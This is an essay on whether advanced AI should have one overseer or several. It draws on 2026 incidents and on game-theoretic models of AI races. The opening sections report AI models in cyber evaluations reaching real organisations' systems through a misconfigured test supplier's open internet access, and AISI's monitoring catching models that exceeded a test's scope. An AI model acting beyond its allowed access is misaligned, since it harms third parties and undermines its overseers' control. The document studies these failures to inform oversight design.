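In 2026, four developers had incidents that traced back to the same outside supplier, Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It has about 45 employees and several of the largest developers as customers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Irregular can't stop a release, so it is not an overseer in the sense used here, but overseers rely on the evidence it produces.

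Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models had similar instructions. But in some tests built by Irregular, a testing partner, internet access was open, and models got into the systems of real organisations, apparently assuming at first that these were part of the exercise. Three developers have named Irregular in their own statements. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, covers three cases, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later counted four, all in tests built by Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, which it said was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular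 in a statement that appears in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Google's case came out last, in September, when the company confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that the breaches involving all four developers were part of the same issue, according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* in The Business Times. Other developers may also have been affected. When only three were publicly known, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether any other customers had had the problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

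The accounts differ on some details. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the fault to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest were in April. These discrepancies don't undermine Constantin's main point. Four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do, while one badly configured test environment is mostly evidence about how companies manage a supplier.

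Anthropic and Irregular could both have found the fault. Anthropic lists measures that might have caught it earlier, including checks on internet access before the tests began, live monitoring, and closer reading of the records by either company. Anthropic put the problem down to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The failure looks a little like the slackening that Sagan feared, but there is no evidence that either company made less effort because it was counting on the other.

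The discovery began with a different failure at a competitor, OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 test runs for anything similar, and by the next day it had found its three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own incident on 29 July. The developers shared a faulty supplier, but one of them found the fault by searching its own records. A single overseer with access to every developer's test records could have seen that the incidents had a common origin, if it had thought to look.

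Containment failed at Irregular, but none of these accounts suggests that Irregular misjudged how dangerous a model was, so the case is only indirect evidence about false approvals. Still, if Irregular's tests had understated what models could do, the boards of several companies would have relied on the same misleading evidence.

The incidents also resemble Sagan's problem with recruiting guards, because every additional evaluator has to run powerful models, often with their usual safeguards off, in another environment that may leak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had a separate leak that July, when it deliberately allowed internet access during a test but did not specify how the models could use it. OpenAI reports that AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's.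 AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the fault at Irregular went unnoticed from spring until late July. Monitoring each test site closely would probably have reduced the harm more than changing the number of evaluators.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out an exercise that came closer to Landau's idea of an independent backup. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic looked for problems such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. It was concerned by how readily two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, went along with harmful requests. OpenAI tested, among other things, how well models resisted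 users who tried to get round the models' rules and how often they made up facts. It found that Anthropic's models avoided many factual errors by declining to answer, which made them less useful.

Two companies that design their tests separately are less likely to miss the same problems than two that send their models to one contractor. But the exercise in which two companies tested each other's models was weaker than a second overseer would be. The models were already on sale, neither company could withdraw the other's, and each needed its rival's cooperation to test them without the usual safeguards.

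### Two regulators may be harder to corrupt

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates at the public's expense. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort analysed one form of it in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a company knows its own costs better than the government does, and the government relies on regulators to learn them. A regulator who learns something the company wants to hide can keep quiet in return for a share of the profit. To prevent this, the government has to pay the regulator at least as much for reporting honestly as the largest bribe the company would offer.

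If the government divides the work between two regulators, each learns only part of the truth about the company and doesn't know what the other has learnt. Neither can guarantee the company that nothing will be reported, so the company would pay less for either one's silence. The government can then pay less to keep both honest.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this might work for AI. Hiding a dangerous test result is worth $10 million to a developer, and one overseer has found it. The developer could pay up to $10 million for silence, so the overseer would have to gain at least that much from reporting to refuse. Suppose a second, honest overseer examining the same system has a 50% chance of finding the result too. Bribing the first overseer would then keep the result hidden only half the time, so the largest bribe worth paying would be $5 million. If the second overseer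 were certain to find the result, bribing the first would gain the developer nothing.

This depends on the overseers not colluding. If they can negotiate a joint price for silence, the company is in effect dealing with a single overseer again. The model also requires an honest government above them that can reward or punish both. If the overseers are honest anyway, the model gives no reason to separate them, and the extra staff and paperwork would bring no benefit.

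Separate company boards don't provide this protection, because each oversees a different company. What OpenAI's board learns about OpenAI doesn't reduce what Anthropic would gain from its own board's silence. A developer that answers to its own board, to US officials and to the European Commission fits the model better, as long as all three can learn about the same dangers. The model is also about bribery, or something close to it, but an overseer can be captured without payment. People who work closely with a developer may come to see risk as its staff do, or depend on its goodwill for access to models. A second overseer would not help much with that if it hired from the same small pool of reviewers.

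Dividing oversight also changes who can afford to lobby. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared central and scattered international institutions, drawing on trade, climate and other areas. They thought a central body might be cheaper to capture, since lobbyists need to influence only one place, and cited undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they added that powerful interests can send people to every body's meetings, while poorer countries and campaign groups cannot. A large AI company facing five regulators may therefore have less influence over each of them but also meet less opposition at their meetings.

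### Learning from different rules

Nobody yet knows which safety rules work best for advanced AI. If one overseer applies a single set of rules everywhere, it learns how that set performs but little about the alternatives. Several overseers can try different rules and copy the ones that succeed. This works only if the rules differ in ways that affect the results, people can tell which rules did better, and someone is willing to try a new rule first.

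Being the first to try a new safety test may not be worth it for any single developer. Suppose a trial would cost $6 million, and four developers could all use the results, which would be worth $5 million to each. Together they would gain $20 million from a $6 million trial, but a developer that paid for the trial alone would lose $1 million, so all four wait.

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad found that, besides waiting for each other, districts that decide separately try policies that are too different. They modelled districts, which could be US states, with different policy preferences. Each decides whether to pay for an experiment and which policy to try. Everyone can see whether it succeeds, and a district can copy a neighbour's success, although it gains less from a policy far from its own preferences. The districts would do best together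 if they tried fairly similar policies, so that each could use the others' results. They choose policies further apart because a district that tries something its neighbour wouldn't want to copy gives the neighbour a reason to run its own experiment.

Callander and Harstad proposed letting the districts experiment first and having the central government impose a common policy afterwards. Each district then wants its own policy to become the common one, so it has more reason to experiment and to choose a policy that others could accept. For AI, this would mean letting developers or countries try different safety rules for a limited time, then making the most successful ones binding on all. Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles and add specific rules later would allow this.

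It is harder to judge which rules worked for catastrophic risks than for most policies. Suppose one rule leaves a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and another leaves 0.1%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years is about 95% under the first rule and 99.5% under the second, so five years without one would reveal little about which rule is safer. The first clear result might be a catastrophe, which would also hit the people who had chosen the safer rule. Experiments with different rules are more useful for things that happen often, such as whether auditors find faults that researchers have planted in a model, or how long staff take to notice that a test environment is leaking.

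Overseers can also learn from small failures, but only if they hear about them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and it then urged other developers to do the same. In a later post, Anthropic said it had also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation initially planned to last eight weeks. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce its own incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular waited to publish its account until all the customers concerned had commented. The four developers had known since late July, but seven weeks passed between the first public statement and the last. Other evaluators could have used that time to check their own systems for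 the same fault.

A single overseer would have received all the reports and could have passed on a warning immediately. A rule requiring every developer and evaluator to report such incidents promptly to all the overseers would allow the same quick warning and leave the overseers free to try different methods.

### Too much power in one place

An honest and capable common overseer would still hold a great deal of power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a related danger from merging the developers themselves. It considers combining all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, into one project with close ties to the US government. Forethought says it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but its best guess is that the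 merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and it would have no Western rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. Without competitors offering similar systems, it could keep its best ones to itself, so fewer outsiders could discover whether someone had secretly made them loyal to a particular person. The project's close ties to the government would also leave fewer independent institutions to resist a small group that tried to seize lasting control. Forethought accepts that a charter could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but doubts that the project would comply once it was powerful, since nothing comparable to competition would force it to.

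The analysis's conclusions about security and rivalry with China are less certain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up.

Forethought also says its guess could be wrong if only a single project could protect its models against theft, or if regulation failed to restrain competing companies. The comparison also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, and says many people would put it higher. Someone who thought it was 50%, and who expected a single project to be much more careful, could accept all of Forethought's claims about power and still want the merger.

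Merging developers is a much larger step than merging their oversight. If one body had to approve the projects of six competing companies, those companies would still employ experts who could examine one another's products, and would still have to sell useful systems to the public to stay in business. Most of the reasons for fearing a single project would therefore be weaker. Forethought itself suggests having several projects, each needing a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system.

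A single overseer could still misuse its power to approve projects. A government that controlled it could delay companies that criticised the government and approve those that supported it, and a refused company would have no other overseer to turn to. An overseer that can only refuse projects, has to publish its reasons and answers to a court has less room for abuse than one that can also tell companies what to build. The court could read any dangerous technical details in private.

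### Slow to build and slow to change

Cihon and colleagues wrote about international institutions, and some of their concerns apply best to a common overseer that covers many countries. One is that such bodies take a long time to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Companies may train several generations of AI models in that time.

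Negotiators setting up a common overseer also have to choose between broad membership and strict rules. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Countries with leading AI developers have more to lose from strict rules than other countries, and may stay out. A common overseer would then miss the developers that matter most. Several smaller agreements might get those countries to accept at least some of the rules.

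A central body may adapt poorly to change and do a lot of damage when it fails. Cihon and colleagues point out that many issues would depend on one institution, and that a very public failure could discredit better proposals that come later. An ineffective body that survives may be just as bad, because it keeps a better one from taking its place. A system of several institutions, they say, would fail this way only if all of them broke down or stopped adapting at the same time.

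That last comparison fits some failures better than others. If five institutions are trying to improve safety standards and four make no progress, the fifth can still produce something that everyone uses. But if each institution is the only overseer of one developer, and a disaster at any developer would harm everyone, one institution's failure may be enough to cause that harm. Like Landau's spare parts, several institutions also add less resilience if they share the same weakness.

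Separate institutions can even work against one another. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries eventually had to amend the treaty. Something similar could happen in AI if a privacy regulator made developers delete records that a safety regulator needed to investigate an incident.

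Cihon and colleagues think a central body need not be brittle. They suggest periodic renegotiation, a structure that can take on new subjects one at a time, and sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless renewed. A common overseer for AI whose powers lapsed after five years would be easier to replace if it had performed badly, but developers who disliked it for performing well would also know when to lobby against it.

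## How competition between developers changes spending on safety

An overseer usually sees a project only after its developer has decided how much time, staff and compute to spend on making it safe. Competitors can influence that decision. Suppose overseers wrongly approve 10% of unsafe projects, and competition raises the number of unsafe projects from 10 to 20 in every 100 proposed. The expected number of unsafe projects approved then doubles from one to two, even though overseers are as careful as before.

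### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as one in which a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whoever caused it. Even so, a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting its precautions, and its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs.

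An invented example shows why the number of teams might matter. Suppose full safety precautions slow a team by one unit of speed, half the precautions slow it by half a unit, and teams consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. If the leading team could work at a speed of 0.9 without precautions and its closest rival at 0.6, the leader can give up at most 0.3 units of speed for safety, which is the size of its lead. If it gave up more, the rival could overtake it by dropping almost all its own precautions, and would have nothing to lose by doing so.

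If the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best of n teams leads the second best by 1/(n + 1) on average. The average lead shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five, because a larger field is more likely to include a team close behind the leader. If the leader's safety level equals its lead, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus that level, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

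The example is extreme because the teams hate losing so much. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called this feeling enmity and let it vary in their model. A team that much prefers a rival's win to a disaster won't abandon its precautions to catch up, so the leader can keep more of its own.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, points out that the 2016 model also assumes that the other teams stop as soon as one succeeds, and that only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. This assumption fits a danger that appears only when a team finishes. If the danger can also arise during training or testing, a developer in fourth place can cause a disaster too.

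### Dividing a fixed pool among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies increases the share spent on speed.

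Moving money from safety to speed gets a company to AGI sooner and, if it has rivals, also improves its chance of beating them. Because of this added incentive, fragmentation makes AGI arrive sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely if somebody reaches it. The chance of a catastrophe by any given date therefore rises too.

In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for companies until their number exceeds a critical market size. Beyond that, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. In a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

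Some invented figures show how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs every company 20, and AGI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so every company would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that watches a rival build it can expect −0.4 × 20, or −8, so a company that expects a rival to build AGI does better by building it first.

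The expected loss from the catastrophe is 8 in both cases, so only the prize affects the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this a cancellation effect. However, the losses cancel completely only if a company's decision to race has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. With five equal companies, one that stays in the race has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10/5 − 8, or −6.8. It would do better to leave if its departure cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to below 34%.

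Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it also reduces the chance that AGI, once reached, ends in catastrophe, but above that size it increases the chance. When there are few companies, each has enough to gain from a safe outcome to spend some of the extra money on safety. When there are many, they mainly want to stop one another from winning, and the extra money lets them all develop AGI faster.

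Limiting compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers, because they might spend less on safety. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical size. The answer presumably depends on how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes.

Adding another developer does not necessarily make things worse, though. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a public project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. UChicago Harris quotes him as saying that companies may want regulation for selfish reasons, since limits on everyone would ease the pressure to cut corners.

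### How long one developer will wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much faster developers would advance AI if they competed than if one limit applied to all of them. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer in the model spends 5% of its compute on safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research that makes its models more capable.

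Since the share for safety research is fixed, a developer in this model increases safety by going slower. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability. It also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, but in Gan's main case the extra learning lowers risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

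The terms have the following meanings:

- e^(−hazard) is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe during the takeoff period. Hazard here is danger added up over time. A hazard of 0.1 means about a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance.
- e^(−rT) makes later rewards worth less. T is the number of months until the developer reaches the end of the takeoff period, and r is the monthly discount rate.
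- B is the value that the developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, Π is the additional prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning the prize.

The chance p depends on who arrives first. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. κ therefore measures how much speed improves the chance of winning the prize. In Gan's main case κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

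Now suppose N identical developers are level and one of them arrives a month later. It loses a fraction r of its expected payoff through discounting. Its chance of winning, which was 1/N, also falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). The prize is worth Nπ times the developer's expected payoff, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. Multiplying the fall in its chance of winning by Nπ gives a further loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, again as a fraction of its expected payoff.

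In return the developer gets a little more safety. Let V be the amount by which the industry's hazard would fall if every developer took an extra month. When only one does, the hazard falls by V/N, because the others' systems are as dangerous as before. The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. But under a common rule, every developer arrives a month later, so no one's chance of winning changes and the industry's hazard falls by the full V. The extra month is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r.

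The main case has three developers, with r at 0.25% a month and π at one half, so Nr is 0.75%. A third of that is ordinary impatience, and the rest arises because each developer ignores the danger its own speed creates for the other two. The term for the prize, 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, adds 7.5%, which brings the total to about 8.3%. A developer deciding alone will therefore wait another month only if an extra month for everyone would cut the hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times the 0.0025 needed under a common rule.

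The hurdle determines how much of its compute each developer spends on capability research, and with it the chance of catastrophe.

| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, each for itself | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, each for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers, each for itself | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
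| Three developers, each for itself, if speed did not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for three developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These are illustrative scenarios, not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and chose κ so that three competing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The row for three developers is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it.

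The most useful comparison for choosing between split and common oversight is between three developers who set their own pace, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the same three under a common rule, with a 6% chance. The number of companies and their technology stay the same, so the whole difference comes from who sets the pace. When Gan instead started from a 25% chance for three competing developers, a common rule reduced it to 3.8%.

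The common rule in this comparison is close to a ban on capability research, since it would hold that research to less than a thousandth of all compute for nearly six years. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a rule that added a year, which in the main case would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

The developers in the model have no overseers. A board that shared its company's goals would approve the pace the company had already chosen. A board that cared more about the public could insist on going slower, though one developer's restraint does much less than a rule for all three. A common overseer could achieve the same benefits as that rule if it had power over the pace of research. If it could only judge whether each system was safe enough, developers would still gain by finishing first.

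Making developers spend more on safety research reduces risk less than one might expect, because developers who face less danger go faster. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, developers also raised their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

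Gan also separated the two reasons for racing. In the main case, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if speed did not help anyone to win the prize, and to 33% if developers still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger they caused to each other. The prize therefore matters more in this case, and sharing out the profits of AI would do most good. In the scenario that starts from 25%, the neglected danger to others matters slightly more on average, so making developers liable for harm to others might do more than sharing profits.

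In the model, publishing research can remove both reasons to race. If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up everyone, so each would have to consider the whole danger. Developers would then voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Any of these could restart the race.

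The model works less well at lower levels of danger. If a full-speed takeoff had less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of κ would make three developers settle on spending half their compute on capability research, because they would spend more than that even without a prize for speed. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the chance of catastrophe have been 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the figure for his model should be higher, because those estimates cover all futures, including ones without a fast takeoff. But someone who thinks even a fast takeoff has only a 5% chance of catastrophe will learn little from his main case.

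The calculation also understates the cost of racing because it doesn't count money from customers during the 15-month takeoff period towards a developer's payoff. As a result, four or five competing developers put all their compute except the safety share into capability research and have nothing left to sell. A real company would still have to pay its bills during that time.

### What each model holds fixed

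Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide one pool of resources among more companies, while Gan gives every new developer as much compute as the others already have. The difference matters when staff leave a strict developer and start a company. If they hire former colleagues and rent chips that their old employer would otherwise have used, they are dividing the existing pool. If investors buy them new chips, the situation is more like Gan's.

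Gan also holds the industry's total hazard at a given pace constant in his main figures, whatever the number of developers. This lets him isolate the effect of rivalry, but it means that adding a fourth developer reduces the danger from each of the other three by a quarter. That is hard to believe if the danger is that a system escapes its maker's control, because a new company doesn't make existing systems easier to control.

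Gan therefore tried assuming instead that each developer adds the same hazard no matter how many others there are. The table shows the results of his formulas for two to five developers, with a prize worth three times B and the other values as in the main case.

| Developers | Hurdle if the industry's total hazard is fixed | Hurdle if each developer's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
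| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

If each developer's hazard is fixed, the hurdle stops rising after three developers and then falls a little. In a larger field, a month's head start adds less to any one developer's chance of winning, while each still has B to lose in a catastrophe. Each may therefore go slightly slower when a fourth or fifth joins. Total risk still rises from one to five developers in Gan's calculations, because more systems can go wrong.

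Under this alternative, adding a fourth or fifth developer is dangerous because every additional system brings its own hazard, rather than because rivalry makes everyone reckless. A common rule can solve the problem of recklessness without limiting the number of companies. To address the added hazard, the rule would have to become stricter as companies joined, or limit how many could build such systems.

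Polborn, who co-wrote the 2026 model with the fixed pool, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of companies a year earlier. In his earlier model, each competitor decides how powerful to make a dangerous technology. The technology causes a catastrophe if its power exceeds a threshold that nobody knows. If there is no catastrophe, more powerful versions have a better chance of winning.

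The chance of catastrophe depends only on the most powerful version anyone builds. A competitor who is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. Everyone therefore ends up equally cautious, and the competitor who values winning most determines how low that level of caution can be. If company boards behaved like this, the least cautious board would decide for the whole industry, as in the unilateralist's curse.

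A second competitor makes matters much worse in this model, but a third or a fourth can make them better. In a crowded field a little more power is less likely to decide who wins, so there is less reason to take the risk. The strength of the temptation is proportional to

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)),

where N is the number of competitors and π now stands for the prize's value to the most eager competitor, as a multiple of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If the prize is worth a tenth of that loss, the temptation is about a third weaker with five competitors than with two. If the prize is worth as much as the loss, two and three competitors are equally bad. Above that level three are worse than two. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone would presumably put the prize well below the loss, which is the case where two competitors are the most dangerous number.

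Polborn's model leaves out two reasons that additional developers increase risk in the other models. First, restraint requires no spending, so competition cannot lead companies to shift money from safety to speed. Second, a single threshold applies to all companies, so a fifth company that builds at the same level as the other four adds no risk. It would add some if each company could also have its own accidents.

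In all these models, a single developer is more careful than two competing developers, but the models differ on what happens when there are more than two. In Gan's main case, a common rule gives three developers the same reason to wait as a single developer, without the concentration of power a merger would bring. The argument for limiting all developers is therefore stronger than the argument for reducing their number from five to three.

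Competition doesn't always make developers hurry. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci found that, to gain an advantage, companies may release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but they may also wait too long to let rivals discover the problems first. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes cases in which two companies advance only as fast as safety does.

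### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple AI race in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned them 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

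The winner risked losing all their points, and this risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

The researchers found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although they had predicted before collecting the data that people would choose it less often at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

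The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In the researchers' fullest statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Being behind also seemed to make players less careful, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect of their positions was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

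If developers respond to one another as these players did, an overseer who lets one developer cut corners may also make its rivals less careful. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the number of developers, because it always had two players. A player's unsafe choices also put only that player's points at risk, whereas the models above are largely about people who endanger everyone. Players with a few points at stake may also behave differently from a board with shareholders and lawyers.

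Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as players and extended it to races with three, four and five players. They tested seven models. The share of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. It depended on the model, and sometimes on the kind of executive the researchers told it to play.

These results, which the researchers describe as exploratory, are weak evidence against the theory that more rivals mean less safety. In comprehension tests, a model could recall the rules well and still get the score wrong or miscalculate its expected winnings. Giving the models correct arithmetic could change their later choices.

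Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs. The players split a fixed benefit each round, and anyone who chose Safe had 1 point deducted. If all chose Safe, each had a net gain of about 0.33 points a round in a race of three but a net loss of 0.2 points in a race of five. A difference in behaviour between the two races could therefore come from the payoffs as much as from the number of rivals.

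### When customers pay for safety

So far the prize has gone to whoever is fastest or most powerful. In many markets customers also care about safety, and a company that has fewer accidents can take business from the others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market of this kind, in which a provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies that use it to serve their own customers. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

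Accidents cost the travel agencies money, for instance by damaging their reputation. Each agency can reduce accidents by paying for additional safety training. Tsoy found that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on this training than would maximise their combined profits.

His formula for sales shows why. Suppose two agencies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), and each has a cost of 0.4 per sale, including the cost of accidents. If one of them cuts its cost to 0.3 through safety training, its profit before paying for the training rises by about 49%, while its competitor's falls by about 11%. Because the agency counts its own gain but not its competitor's loss, it may pay for training that the two agencies would have rejected if they had decided together.

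Competition for business can thus make developers move too fast in Gan's model and invest more in safety in Tsoy's. In Gan's model, a developer wins business by arriving early, and a catastrophe hurts its rivals as much as itself. In Tsoy's, a company wins business by having fewer accidents, and an accident hurts the company that uses the faulty system. Which model fits better depends on the kind of harm. A company whose chatbot insults customers will probably lose some of them to a competitor. After a catastrophe that harmed everyone, customers might have no unharmed competitor to switch to.

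Tsoy restricts his model to smaller, repeated failures and leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers would struggle to reward protection against catastrophe. They see a chatbot's mistakes every week, but a few years without a disaster wouldn't show them which developer is safer. When each developer has its own auditor and tests, customers have to guess which one is safer. An overseer that tested every developer the same way and published the results would let customers compare them.

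Even for ordinary failures, the result is less encouraging about frontier developers than about their customers. In Tsoy's model, a frontier developer is the provider, which may spend too little on safety because it cannot collect the full value of its safety work to the companies that use its AI. Suppose $3 million of safety work would save two companies $2 million each. The work is worth doing, but a provider that could recover only half the savings through higher fees would get back $2 million and lose $1 million.

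A minimum safety standard raises spending on safety in this model, whether it applies to the provider or to the companies using its system. A strict standard also cuts profits, and the provider may leave the market if the cut is large enough. The exit of an unsafe provider from a strict country's market might not remove the risk, because the provider could still train and sell its models somewhere else.

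## Compute that can move to a less strict overseer

An overseer who expects developers to move their training runs elsewhere may decide not to tighten a standard. Economists have long studied local governments that hesitate to tax factories for the same reason, fearing the factories will move to the next town. Their models show how far this fear can lower standards and when competition does no harm.

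### How mobile capital holds down public spending

*Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) models a country of many small, identical districts with a fixed total stock of capital, which moves to wherever it earns most. Each district pays for public services by taxing the capital inside its borders, because its only other tax, a fixed charge per resident, is limited. A district that raises its capital tax expects to lose some capital to the others, so its residents would give up more than they got back in services. Every district therefore provides too few public services.

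A safety requirement resembles such a tax, except that developers meet it with safety work. Suppose an overseer requires s dollars of safety work for each of the K units of compute in its territory, or sK dollars in all. Let ε, the elasticity, be the percentage of compute that leaves for each 1% rise in the requirement. The overseer then raises s by a small amount Δ.

- If no compute left, safety work would grow by KΔ.
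- The rise is a fraction Δ/s of the old requirement, so a fraction εΔ/s of the compute leaves. That is KεΔ/s units, and each takes s dollars of safety work with it, a loss of KεΔ.
- Safety work therefore grows by only KΔ(1 − ε).

People in the territory still pay the full KΔ. The owners of the compute don't bear this cost, since they can earn the going return elsewhere, so it falls on those who can't move, such as landowners and power companies. If another dollar of safety work is worth b dollars to the territory, tightening pays as long as b × KΔ(1 − ε) is more than KΔ. The overseer stops when

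b = 1/(1 − ε).

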